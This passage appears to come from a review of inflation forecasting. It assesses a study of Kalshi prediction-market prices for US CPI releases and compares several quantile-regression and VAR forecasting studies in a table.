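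*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) uses prices from Kalshi, an exchange where traders buy contracts on events such as monthly CPI inflation above 0.3%. If "above 0.3%" costs 60 cents and "above 0.4%" costs 25 cents, the implied probability of a figure between them is about 35%. The main sample has 282 distributions built from such prices for headline CPI and 240 for core, but they cover only 46 and 39 releases because Angelini recorded prices at up to seven points between 30 days and one hour before each release.

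The market's mean forecast beat both benchmarks for headline inflation, with an RMSE of 0.17 points, compared with 0.33 for a no-change forecast and 0.27 for a six-month average. For core inflation, its RMSE was 0.118, slightly worse than the six-month average's 0.111.

Angelini then studied the market's forecasts after inflation had surprised the economists in the Reuters poll. The market's mean for the next release stayed close to the new consensus, but its tail probabilities changed. After an upward surprise of 0.1 points, its probability of monthly inflation above 0.3% was 4.7 percentage points higher, with the current consensus held fixed. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.3 to 9 points. The market was not significantly more likely to expect a figure above the consensus itself.

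The tail probabilities were also informative about outcomes. Angelini compared the probability of inflation above 0.4%, one hour before 77 headline and core releases, with the outcome. In the third of releases with the highest probabilities, the average probability was 61% and inflation passed 0.4% in 58% of cases. In the lowest third, the average probability was zero, yet inflation passed 0.4% in two of 26 cases. When the probabilities were taken a week before release, it did so in five of the 25 cases in the lowest third. Some of these zeros may come from thresholds at which few people traded, but taken literally, a zero gives an infinite log score if inflation passes the threshold.

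In the result most relevant to point forecasts, Angelini counts 30 releases for which the market's mean was within 0.05 points of the consensus while the probability of inflation above 0.4% was in the top third. Inflation passed 0.4% in half of them, compared with 26% of all releases. The top third of the one-hour sample contains only 26 releases, so the 30 must come from some other grouping.

The market's mean may be close to the consensus and still be high. If both are 0.4%, a symmetric distribution gives a probability of nearly 50% to a higher figure, and the tail adds no information. Angelini's regressions therefore control for the consensus and the range of economists' forecasts. The tail probability still helped to predict inflation above 0.3% and above 0.5%. For 0.4%, the threshold used to pick out the 30 episodes, the coefficient was 0.36 with a standard error of 0.19, just short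 of significance at the 5% level.

A practical test with 40 headline releases, 13 of them above 0.4%, is weaker evidence than it appears. A rule that raised an alarm when the Reuters consensus exceeded 0.4% caught eight of the 13 with no false alarms. A rule that raised one when the market probability of a release above 0.4% was at least 50% caught ten, with one false alarm. The market rule was therefore right 36 times out of 40 and the consensus rule 35 times. A market probability of at least 50% means that the market's median is at least 0.4%, so the test compares two measures of the centre.

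Most of these events are not tails in the sense used here. Monthly inflation passed 0.3% in 51% of the 77 releases, 0.4% in 26% and 0.5% in 14%. The market did well on the 0.5% threshold, the closest to a tail event, with a Brier score of 0.045, compared with 0.123 for a forecaster who knew the overall frequency in advance and always quoted it. However, inflation passed 0.5% in only eleven releases, and the forecast horizon was one hour. The evidence supports using these markets to watch the next data release, but it can't show how well they assess the risk of high inflation over a year.

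### The studies side by side

In the table, ratios below 1 favour the new model. "Not scored" means the comparison described above gives no separate score for that part of the distribution.

| Study | Inflation data and horizon | Benchmark | Centre | Whole distribution | Upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenza and colleagues | Euro area, year-on-year, 2002–2022; 3–12 months | 500 linear autoregressions | RMSE ratio 0.98–1.23 for headline, against Eurosystem staff | CRPS ratio 1.02–1.10 headline, 0.95–1.00 core | Not scored |
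| Blaha and colleagues | Czech monthly change, 2011–2025; 3–12 months | 500 linear quantile regressions | RMSE ratio 0.88–1.00 after reweighting | CRPS ratio 0.95–1.00 | Not scored; surge passed the 95% quantile |
| *Quantile VARs and Macroeconomic Risk Forecasting* | US, 112 variables, 40 years; 1–12 months | Three vector autoregressions | No gain singled out for prices | No gain singled out for prices | No gain singled out for prices |
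| Caldara and colleagues | US, 24 price series, 1976–2022, in-sample; 12 months | Quantile regression with two predictors | Not scored | Not scored | Median weighted ratio 0.83 |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | US CPI, 2014–2019; 1 and 4 quarters | Quantile regression on past inflation | Not scored | Lowest ratio for much of the period | Lowest ratio for much of the period |
| Angelini | US monthly change, 85 releases; 30 days to 1 hour | Past inflation; observed frequency for the tail | RMSE ratio 0.51 headline, 0.97 core, against no change | Not scored | Brier ratio 0.37 for inflation above 0.5% |

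The strongest upper-tail results are in the rows with the weakest benchmarks. Quantile regression on past inflation and one financial index uses little information about where prices are heading, and the Bank of England's fan charts also beat regressions of this type. Quantile models had no comparable advantage over vector autoregressions with stochastic volatility, which are a harder benchmark for inflation.

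The test periods differ in how much of the surge they cover. Kobayashi and colleagues' test ends before it, as does the out-of-sample check on the factor model. Lenza and colleagues' test ends in December 2022, when euro-area inflation was still near its peak, so it includes the rise but not the fall. This favours models whose forecasts happened to be high in 2021 and does not penalise those that stayed too high afterwards. The Czech test and the factor model's in-sample comparison both cover the rise and the fall.

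The hardest thing to work out from published tables is whether a gain comes from location or spread. For the factor model, this requires the ratio of pinball losses at the median, which is missing. If that ratio is also about 0.83, the gain comes mostly from better forecasts of where inflation is going. If it is close to 1, the gain comes from the spread or the skew, and the case for using the model to measure inflation-at-risk is much stronger.
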